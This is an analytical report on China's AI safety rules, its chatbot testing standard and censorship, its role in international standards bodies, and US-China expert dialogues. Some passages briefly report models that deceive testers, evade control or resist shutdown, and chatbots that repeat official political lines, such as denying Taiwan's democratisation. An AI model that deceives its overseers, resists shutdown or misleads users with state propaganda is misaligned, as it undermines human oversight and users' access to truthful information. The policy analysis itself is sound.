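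The technical requirements changed quickly too. TC260 published a first version in February 2024, a draft standard followed in May, and the government issued the final standard in April 2025. According to CSET, the final text has much more detail on personal information and copyright than the draft. Officials can raise a pass mark without rewriting the law because the numbers are in the standard, not in the regulation that sets out the duties.

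Forty-one organisations drafted the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, RealAI and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Engineers who build chatbots are likely to know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their own products can pass. Another country could use industry expertise in the same way, though it would be wise to give users and independent researchers more of a say.

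Unlike penalties after launch, checks before launch let a regulator stop a bad product before anybody uses it. They also give companies a reason to keep test results and data records that they might not otherwise keep. The simpler registration for apps built on a filed model saves small companies from repeating the most expensive tests.

Little evidence exists on whether these rules have reduced harm. Nobody seems to have compared Chinese chatbots before and after the filing requirement, or filed services with unfiled ones. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. A rule that requires new tests after every important update is hard to enforce when updates arrive every few weeks.

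In CAICT's tests, Chinese coding models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time. This shows that major Chinese developers could release models with serious weaknesses while these rules were in force. The result is only indirect evidence about whether filing works, because CAICT tested open-source models rather than filed chatbots.

### The same tests enforce censorship

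Critics such as Alex Colville of the China Media Project consider these details beside the point because the tests' first priority is the party's political security. In their view, calling the system "AI safety" makes censorship sound like consumer protection.

The text of the standard supports much of this. Its list of risks begins with inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and the next item includes harming the national image. Companies need at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks listed under socialist values, compared with 100 for each form of discrimination. At least 400 of the 2,000 test questions must cover those risks. Under the standard, accuracy also depends partly on whether an answer agrees with "mainstream perception", which is a poor test of truth where the state has so much influence over what counts as mainstream.

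Sample questions make the political purpose clearer. A body that played a key role in drafting the standard helped create one set of these questions, which its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. In this set, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity". Academic research and public art can also count as terrorism or extremism.

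Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and praised the government's efforts to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but also promoted government initiatives and appreciation of Uyghur culture within the limits of national unity. When he asked GLM-4.5 about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that there was "no such thing".

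Colville's test was small, with two questions and a handful of answers, and he ran it before the current standard took effect, so it can't show that the standard caused the answers. But he reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a foreign service, so a filter on DeepSeek's own app in China can't explain the model's reply. The political line was probably in the model itself, and foreign companies and users who download it may therefore get the same answers.

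The limit on refusals stops companies from blocking every question about China, but the answers still have to pass the content test, so they can't contradict the party. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to make their chatbots repeat the official position, as GLM-4.5 did on Taiwan. This may mislead users more than a refusal would, because a refusal at least shows them that something is off limits.

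Colville overstates one point when he writes that these questions are not for testing AI on issues such as suicide or radicalisation, since the standard's categories include physical and mental health as well as extremism. The same tests can protect a distressed teenager and suppress information about Uyghurs. That makes the objection more serious, because nobody can legally run a public chatbot in China by accepting the protective tests and rejecting the censorship tests.

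### What depends on party control

Many of the procedures would work without the political list. A regulator in Canada or Brazil could require companies to test a chatbot before launch, set limits on both harmful answers and needless refusals, and publish a register of approved services. It could replace the eight risks under socialist values with risks such as instructions for making weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Age limits for companion chatbots and independent review of dangerous research don't require party control either.

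Other parts would be harder to adopt. If a democratic government had to approve chatbots because they could influence public opinion, it could use that power to silence its critics. Even if the first version of the rules contained no political tests, a later government could add them. American courts would probably treat such a system as a restriction on speech before publication, which the US constitution rarely allows. Requiring a company to test whether its model helps people build a biological weapon would raise fewer of these problems.

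The speed of Chinese rule-making also has political causes. The CAC can issue a binding regulation without persuading a parliament, and few companies would challenge it in court. Dai Xin of Peking University, in the same Legal Daily interview as Zhi, credits experience regulating social media, online games and e-commerce, which gave the government tools it could reuse for AI. Some of these are ordinary consumer protection, but others come from years of policing what people say online. A country without that apparatus would need to set up new offices and hire staff before it could check hundreds of chatbots a year.

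Chinese regulators respond to criticism. They revised the 2023 measures significantly before issuing them, and in the companion rules they dropped demands that companies would have found difficult to meet. A democratic government could also publish a narrow draft, take comments and revise it within months. It would still need a legislature willing to delegate the details, and courts or an independent body to stop the regulator from abusing that power.

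### Severe risks that the binding rules hardly cover

None of the 31 risks in the standard directly concerns a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, breaks into computer networks, deceives its testers or resists being shut down. A company could test for weapons instructions under "terrorism" or under content that other laws prohibit, but the standard doesn't require this. Even if it did, the pass mark would be far too low, because a chatbot can pass while giving one unacceptable answer in ten, and a single usable recipe for a nerve agent could do far more harm than a defamatory remark.

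The rules also apply mainly to services for the public. The standard defines generative AI services as ones that provide content "to the public", so it doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. If the main danger comes from AI systems that carry out tasks inside a laboratory, a test before public launch comes too late. Ethics review happens before a project starts, so it could fill part of this gap if reviewers treat such work as high-risk and know what to look for.

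The EU AI Act goes further here, at least on paper, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found that the clause created no new legal requirements. CAICT has observed that foreign safety tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

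Official concern about severe risks has grown faster than the binding rules. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government warned that the dangers of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were becoming more prominent. In September 2026 the CAC drew attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to a headline in AI Safety in China. Besides its voluntary safety framework, TC260 has published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Some of its suggestions, such as limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene, would also help against loss of control.

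So far, the proposals for a general law don't seem likely to close the gap. The Nanjing draft would treat AI as high-risk if it had capabilities such as "social mobilization" or large-scale dissemination that might cause systemic harm. These criteria draw more on the regulation of online speech than on research into dangerous models. Zhou Hui's idea to let the State Council suspend the most dangerous AI projects would address the problem more directly, but it is still only a proposal.

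## How do these gaps affect international technical standards?

A technical standard is a document that experts agree on so that different organisations build, describe or test something in the same way. AI standards cover matters such as the meaning of "training data", how to measure a system's errors and which records a company should keep. Most are voluntary, like the standard behind China's chatbot tests. However, *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out that a law can make a voluntary standard compulsory, and that an industry can come to treat one as normal practice, which leaves companies little choice. World trade rules also generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that takes no part in drafting standards may therefore have to follow rules written by others.

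The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the secretariat, which circulates documents and organises votes. The chair until the end of 2027, Wael Diab, is also American. China hosted the first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018.

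### One standard's route through the committee

ISO/IEC TS 25568, a guide to the risks of generative AI, is a Chinese-led project that has been going through the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 since 2024. It started with a proposal form, the committee's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). The project leader is Qing An of Alibaba, although the formal proposer was the committee itself, through its manager at ANSI. In the section on gaps in existing standards, the proposers reviewed 16 ISO and IEC documents and argued that none covered the particular risks of generative AI or set out who should deal with them.

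National members voted on the proposal between 29 October 2024 and 22 January 2025. Each participating country has one vote. Under ISO and IEC rules, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also commit to supplying experts. The project passed and went to the working group on trustworthiness, where experts write and debate the text. They are supposed to speak for themselves, not for their governments.

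The committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) went to the national members on 8 May 2026, according to its catalogue entry. It seems to have been planned for August 2025, so the January 2027 publication target looks ambitious. The working group still has to deal with the members' comments, and two-thirds of those voting must approve the result before publication. The document is a technical specification, which is lighter than a full international standard and usually needs one less round of voting.

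The guide is voluntary, but a hospital buying a chatbot could require suppliers to follow it, or a regulator could refer to it in a rule. National and regional bodies can also adopt SC 42's documents as their own. The iTeh Standards catalogue (2025) lists the committee's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, as a European standard, and China has adopted SC 42's work on terminology too.

### China's role in SC 42, the ITU and IEEE

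China is well represented in SC 42. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counts 106 Chinese experts registered with the committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) puts the total at more than 800, so roughly one expert in eight is Chinese. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists Chinese experts as convenors of two of the five working groups, those on data and on computing methods.

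By December 2025 Chinese experts had led six of SC 42's published documents and were leading five more. The committee had published 40 documents by that autumn and was working on 61, so Chinese experts led 15% of the published documents and about 8% of those in progress. For comparison, China's share of English-language safety papers is 12%, and one of the 33 writers of the *International AI Safety Report* works for a Chinese organisation.

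One of the six documents, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how people can keep or regain control of them. Chinese experts have therefore already led international work on a subject close to loss of control.

China is also active in the parent committee, JTC 1. SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that Chinese experts hold 34 leadership posts across JTC 1 and that China proposed 57 new projects in the latest period, up from 36 in the previous one. These figures come from the Chinese side, which has an interest in showing progress, and the proposed projects may not become standards. But the number of posts is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western countries keep China out.

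Some of the informal influence still favours Western participants. ISO lists 29 outside organisations that may read and comment on SC 42's documents but not vote. At least ten are European, including the European Commission and the European Parliament, and none is Chinese. Experts must also argue over fine points of wording in English, which is harder for those who usually work in Chinese.

*Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) classes the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ISO and the IEC as formal standards bodies, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as quasi-formal. The ITU is a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies can join its technical work. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, led it from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese companies have been among its most active contributors.

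IEEE is a US-based professional association in which companies and individuals, not countries, write standards. Chinese groups have done well there too. SESEC credits the Chinese working group on knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them) with the IEEE 2807 family of standards. A researcher from the Chinese bank WeBank chaired the group that wrote IEEE's 2020 guide to federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays with its owners.

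### Where China has little say

The European Commission has asked two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, writes most of them. Once the Commission accepts a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. A company can prove compliance in other ways, but few will want the extra work.

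Only European national standards bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC, so China, like the United States and Japan, has no vote. A Chinese company can send experts if it has a European subsidiary that joins a national body. In 2022 the EU also decided that only national bodies from the EU and its closest partners could make the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. This mostly affected ETSI, where companies such as Huawei are direct members.

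China still has an indirect route into these standards through SC 42. SC 42 cooperates with JTC 21, and its business plan mentions a joint ballot between them on a series of documents about functional safety, meaning protection against dangerous malfunctions. A Chinese expert who improves a draft in SC 42 may therefore improve a later European standard, but Europeans decide which international texts to adopt and what to add.

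The formal standards bodies have been slow to write tests for the most capable models, so laboratories and government institutes have developed their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the thresholds at which they add safeguards, and the network of safety institutes compares testing methods. The network worked on a best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. China isn't a member of the network, so no Chinese institute has a formal say in what counts as best practice.

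These practices can become rules. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 voluntary code for general-purpose models agree to evaluate severe risks with state-of-the-art methods, and regulators will probably look to the institutes and leading laboratories to decide what counts as state of the art. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. China's underrepresentation is therefore worst in the newest and least formal part of standard-setting, where no general rule gives every country a vote.

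### What a missing perspective does to a standard

The simplest problem is translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so SESEC's reports call TC260's new working group, WG9, the "AI Security" group, while *AI Safety in China* calls it the "AI Safety" group. International committees separate the two ideas. For example, the proposal for TS 25568 refers readers to one document for functional safety and another for security threats. A drafter who translates *anquan* as only one of the two may therefore send a proposal to the wrong committee.

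English speakers also disagree about the word "risk". ISO's risk management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A company could manage every threat to its own objectives and still overlook harm to people outside it. This is one reason Europeans have not simply adopted SC 42's risk standards for the Act.

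Language matters even more in testing. Suppose a standard requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests but supplies test requests only in English. A model could pass and still help a user who makes the same requests in Chinese. Translating the requests isn't enough, because people use different slang, code words and tricks in each language. MLCommons, an industry group with liaison status at SC 42, released its safety benchmark in English first and added other languages later. China's chatbot standard also leaves gaps, because companies write their test questions around Chinese law and sensitivities.

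Lists of risks also reflect the law their writers know best. European drafters have to cover threats to the fundamental rights in the EU's charter. The list in the Chinese chatbot standard begins with subversion of state power. The Alibaba-led proposal at SC 42 mentions easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with malware, hallucination, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement and excessive reliance on AI. Most of these risks would be familiar to an American company, and the proposal includes neither the European nor the Chinese list.

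The same subject can end up with separate international and Chinese standards. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud's experts proposed a Chinese national standard on the risks of generative AI while they were still contributing to TS 25568, the international draft. They used that draft as a framework, but one of them told the Chinese committee that the draft's technical specifications were unlikely to work in China without substantial changes. SESEC concluded that the Chinese standard would not count as even a modified adoption of the international text. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first.

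The Chinese drafters helped write the international document, so neglect can't explain why the two documents differ. They wanted to suit domestic law and move faster than ISO. A European supplier that follows the international guide could still fail to satisfy a Chinese customer, and a Chinese supplier could have the same trouble abroad. Better translation and more invitations would help companies notice the differences but wouldn't remove them.

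### Marking AI-generated content for two markets

The rules on marking AI-generated content are a practical example of the burden of parallel requirements. China has a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, to accompany its labelling measures, while Article 50 of the EU AI Act states the duty in general terms.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2025 | August 2026, with a few more months for systems already on the market |
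| Visible label | The provider adds it where content could mislead people. On an image, the text must be at least 5% as high as the shorter side | Whoever uses the system must disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| Hidden mark | A set metadata field, "AIGC", that identifies the provider and the item | Any machine-readable mark that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible |
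| Platforms that spread the content | Must check the metadata and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output | No matching duty in Article 50 |
| Main exception | A user can ask for a copy without the visible label if the provider keeps records for at least six months | Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input |

If a company offers an image generator in Shanghai and Paris, the Shanghai version must print a label of the right size on the picture and fill in the "AIGC" field in the file's metadata. A watermark hidden in the pixels would be welcome but can't replace the field, because Chinese platforms check for the field.

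The metadata field would probably not be enough for Paris. Many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures, so it is hard to call such a mark robust. In its first draft of a voluntary code on marking, from December 2025, the Commission considered no single technique sufficient and combined metadata with an invisible watermark. The company doesn't have to print a label on every picture for European users, but a user who publishes a deepfake has to disclose it.

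The two sets of rules don't conflict, so one file can satisfy both. The company could embed the Chinese field, a signed record of the picture's origin and an invisible watermark in every image, and turn on the visible label by default in China. It would also need a way for others to detect the European mark, and a process for Chinese users who request an unlabelled copy. A large company can manage this easily, but for a small one the main difficulty is knowing that both sets of rules exist and keeping up with changes in two languages.

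An international format accepted in both markets would save some of this work. It would have to allow for the "AIGC" field and be harder to remove than metadata. Drafters who had read only one of the two laws would probably miss one of these requirements.

### TC260's new group and the standards for agents

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre for evaluating information security, and CAICT. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Concordia AI has also joined. Foreign companies can therefore take part in Chinese standard-setting, although membership alone doesn't show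 that anyone adopts their suggestions.

The group's priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents, guardrails for AI systems and ways to grade the security of applications. At its second plenary meeting, in May, it discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 people present, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

The most important proposal for foreign companies may be a mandatory standard on AI agents, which the CAC requested and China Mobile is drafting. It would cover agents that run on phones, on computers or in the cloud and can use other software to carry out tasks. These agents would need a way to identify themselves and limits on which apps and data they could use. Companies would have to keep logs, let a person step in before a high-risk action, and provide a working emergency shutdown.

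Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. Western companies often make the same arguments about European rules. The objection about definitions, at least, deserves an answer before the standard becomes law, because a loose definition could cover anything from an autonomous assistant to a spreadsheet macro.

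TC260 also develops some documents more quickly. It consulted on security requirements for interactions between agents from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). A foreign company without Chinese-speaking staff would have had two weeks to find the draft, translate it, consult its engineers and reply. In April, WG9 had two projects to translate standards into foreign languages, but a translation of a finished standard comes too late to help companies comment on the draft.

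The Chinese counterpart of SC 42 has written a series of documents on how agents connect. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes seven parts, including one that gives each agent an identity code. Others explain how agents find each other and call on tools. The documents are guidance for now, but according to SESEC, experts reporting on the project in December 2025 said the documents might later become voluntary or even mandatory national standards. American companies have published protocols for some of the same functions, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools. If the Chinese and American approaches diverge, developers will have to build software that translates between them.

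### Recognising each other's tests

AI Safety in China reports that at WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou Bowen called for preparing for frontier risks and exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts a test done in another, so a company doesn't have to repeat it.

Mutual recognition has support elsewhere. A World Internet Conference report on AI standards also called on governments to promote it, according to China Daily (2025). A working group at Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) listed it as a consideration in assessing whether AI services meet requirements. In a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's delegate proposes shared terms, comparable risk categories and multilingual tests, followed by mutual recognition of testing and certification.

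Costa Rica is right to put agreement on tests before recognition of results, because recognition is useless if the tests measure different things. China's chatbot tests partly check for agreement with the Communist Party, so no democratic regulator could accept a pass on the whole set as proof of safety. If it knew the prompts and trusted the laboratory, it could accept a single measurement, such as how often a model produced working attack code, and apply its own pass mark.

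There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where governments in the Common Criteria arrangement recognise each other's security certificates for products such as operating systems and smart cards. China uses the same underlying international standard at home but isn't part of the arrangement. Countries found it easier to share a standard than to trust another country's laboratories with sensitive products.

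Another obstacle is that CAICT anonymises most of its results, and a foreign regulator can't recognise a result without knowing which model it belongs to. As a modest start, a Chinese and a foreign institute could run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare their findings. Neither would need access to the other's secrets, and a large difference would show them which part of the method to fix.

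### Could standards carry surveillance norms abroad?

Some Western officials and researchers worry more about China's presence in standards bodies than about its absence. They fear that a technical document could make surveillance or state control seem like ordinary engineering. *China's Standards Development Strategy and Foreign Policy* (Wei, 2021) describes how standards have come to look like a strategic resource in international relations.

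The best-known dispute took place at the ITU. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The newspaper said developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. Critics said the drafts went beyond technical specifications to recommend how to use the technology, and that few human rights experts attended the meetings. The United States had put Dahua on a trade blacklist two months earlier over its role in the repression of Uyghurs.

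The ITU had already approved a general architecture for "intelligent visual surveillance systems" in 2019, and some Chinese-backed work on surveillance continued. But ITU standards remain voluntary, and the reporting alerted other governments to proposals that had received little attention. In 2020, opposition from European countries and others stopped the ITU from taking up "New IP", a plan by Huawei and its partners to redesign the internet's basic protocols. Critics feared it would make central control easier. Part of the problem in the surveillance case seems to have been that some participants were missing, though here they were mostly Western rather than Chinese.

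Shared principles may not prevent such problems. Roberts and colleagues note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. They contrast this with a European ban on facial recognition, although the final AI Act prohibits only some uses. Their main point still holds, because the agreed principle is too vague to settle whether such systems are acceptable. In 2021 the trade publication IPVM reported that Chinese police standards, written with help from Dahua and Hikvision, included categories for ethnicity. If a drafter copied such a category into an international standard, products sold around the world could include it by default.

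The record in SC 42 is more reassuring. The Chinese-led documents deal with subjects such as data quality, measuring performance and computing devices. A document with a harmless title could still contain a harmful clause, but other countries' experts can challenge the text, and a proposal needs far more votes than China's. The proposal for TS 25568 contains no test of loyalty to the party or the state. Alibaba Cloud's plan to rewrite the guide for use in China suggests that Chinese experts keep political requirements for the domestic version, where they don't have to persuade anyone abroad.

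China's identity codes for agents are a harder case. Costa Rica's delegate at the UN also described work on identity and registry systems for agents. A code can show who is responsible when an agent empties a bank account, but it could equally help the authorities trace everything a person asks an agent to do. Its effect depends on details such as whether the code identifies the company or the individual user, who can search the register, and whether they need a court order. If China proposes the system as an international standard, other countries should read the clauses on these details first.

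## What has been tried to bring Chinese and Western experts into one discussion?

In 2020 five researchers in Cambridge and Beijing published a paper in English and Chinese arguing for cooperation on AI ethics and governance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Zeng Yi and Zhe Liu wrote it, drawing on the 2019 workshop of British, Chinese and Japanese scholars. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, an essay in Noema magazine, Gabbott writes that few people outside academia noticed the paper. Experts have since tried much of what it recommended.

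### Agreeing on practice without agreeing on values

The five researchers saw mistrust as one of the biggest obstacles to cooperation, and thought misunderstanding caused more of it than people usually supposed. Their examples of misunderstood subjects included China's social credit system, its 2017 AI plan and privacy. China's police ministry banned 100 apps in 2019 for failing to meet privacy standards, though many people in the West assumed that the country hardly protected personal data. Chinese scholars at the workshop described a similar mistake in China, where people often assume the whole West is like the United States and overlook how different European privacy law is.

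Better information would not resolve some disagreements, such as those over how the state should relate to the individual. For these, the researchers borrowed the idea from law and political philosophy that people can support the same rule for different reasons. Buddhist and Western thinkers understand the human self very differently, yet both can defend human rights. Similarly, a Chinese official and a European lawyer might both insist that people be able to switch off an AI system, one to protect social stability and the other to protect individual dignity.

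The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had objected in 2009 that such rules risk becoming too "thin", or so general that they no longer require anything. The five researchers replied that a rule should be sturdier if several traditions support it, because it doesn't depend on any one of them. They also rejected agreements that lack real content or that one culture imposes on another.

Their reply works for rules that are specific enough to break, but it doesn't show that negotiators will agree on such rules. Wong had in mind the kind of agreement found among the G20 countries, which all endorse fairness in AI but disagree about systems that recognise ethnicity.

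### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Research that needs experts from several cultures | Some joint reports and statements, but American and Chinese researchers were already writing fewer AI papers together by 2023 |
| Good translations of important documents | Partly done, mostly by a few small projects. Joint statements now usually appear in both languages |
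| Major conferences on different continents | Partly done. FAccT, a leading conference on AI ethics, met in Seoul in 2022 and Athens in 2025 |
| Exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs | Little sign of progress on AI governance or safety |

Exchange programmes would probably have done the most to increase the number of people who can read and explain both sides' work, but they depend on visas and goodwill, which academics don't control. Gabbott writes that the first Trump administration seriously debated a full ban on student visas for Chinese citizens. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States said they felt racially profiled by the government.

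### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

One of the main attempts is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track 2 talks, in which experts meet without the power to negotiate for their countries. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Later meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London each ended with a joint statement.

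IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024, has probably attracted the most attention. It proposed five limits: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who took part, said there was "remarkable agreement", Silicon UK reported. The limit on seeking power is less definite than the one on copying, which a laboratory can test for, because each government could decide for itself how much power is "undue".

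In Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for research on ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on evidence that models already deceive people and evade control.

The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published in Chinese and English, is the most practical. Its signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments to require testing before release, to delay dangerous models where necessary, and to put these duties into a legal agreement. They considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, and proposed removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from those models' training data. Yao and Zhang took part, so prominent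 Chinese scientists were prepared to ask for limits on open models while Beijing was promoting them.

The meetings gave the scientists access to officials, at least in China. After the Beijing talks, they presented the red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the research organisation FAR.AI in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The Financial Times took the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of tacit endorsement, in an article reposted on Slashdot as *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*.

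Policies that changed as a result are much harder to find. The best candidate is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 testing programme, whose red lines covered some of the same dangers. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, but they could have taken the idea from Western laboratories' safety policies. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing statement two months before his company made its Seoul promise, which it hadn't kept by late 2025.

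IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories from the first four meetings. People from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, StepFun and RealAI signed at least one statement. Among the leading American laboratories, only Anthropic had an employee on the lists, and nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. The International AI Safety Report had the opposite imbalance, with many reviewers from Western companies and none from Chinese ones. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States, so the series has done less to put Chinese scientists in front of American officials than to put American scientists in front of Chinese officials.

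### Singapore, Wuzhen and Shanghai

In April 2025 the government of Singapore, a country outside both camps, brought together more than 100 researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, to discuss which safety research should come first. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Scientists can follow this research agenda without waiting for their governments, but its effect is hard to trace because many of them were already working on these problems.

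Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, worked together again on the World Internet Conference report of November 2025. The contributors included experts from Russia, Sri Lanka and an Arab technology organisation, but nobody from an American university or AI developer. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the work but was not one of the writers, because the writing group was Chinese. The list of contributors mixes people who supplied text with people who only commented, so being listed is weak evidence that someone endorses the proposal for a UN-centred framework, which was already Beijing's position.

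The report is still useful as a common reference because it lists both the American-backed network of safety institutes and China's initiatives as contributions to governance. Officials on either side rarely do this in speeches.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai has become another meeting place for Chinese and Western experts. In 2025 CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to *World AI Conference Recap*, a special edition of AI Safety in China. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton held private meetings during his visit, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) shows him with Chen Jining, the city's party secretary.

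The 2026 conference was a bigger diplomatic occasion. Besides Xi, the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). For safety experts, the private conversations were probably more useful than the speeches. Graylin learnt from talking to Chinese laboratories there how little attention they gave to loss of control.

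### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) searched 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, for subjects worth discussing in such dialogues. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country told its own people.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of them then separately judged how much the two countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their differences through discussion. "Strong" overlap means that nearly all the material agreed, and "weak" means that most of it showed different understandings or priorities.

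| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting the groups affected |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
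| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs such as data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on fairly undemanding subjects. Almost any government will say that AI should be reliable and that people should be consulted. Both countries list dangerous capabilities as a category, but they often test for different things. In American documents, the question is whether a model makes it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon. CAICT's benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its chatbot requirements in 2024 but removed the passage from a later draft.

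The 2020 paper used privacy as an example of common ground that misunderstanding had hidden, but Siddiqui and colleagues found it to be the only risk with weak overlap. However, they mostly left out laws that weren't specifically about AI, including China's Personal Information Protection Law, so they may have missed some of the agreement.

A larger problem is that American policy has changed since the documents were written. They date from April 2024 or earlier, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The study is still a good guide to what experts could discuss, but not to what the current American government would accept.

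Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss model testing and how to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave commercial product safety to standards bodies. Track 2 dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS, and so has an interest in more dialogues. None of the researchers listed a Chinese employer, which is a weakness in a study of what both sides could agree on.

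### What the governments wrote down and what they only said

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded the agreement in its own written account of the meeting, but they signed no joint text and created no way to check compliance.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their May meeting in Beijing, the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only uncertain promise in the new channels for dialogue. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' official accounts and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

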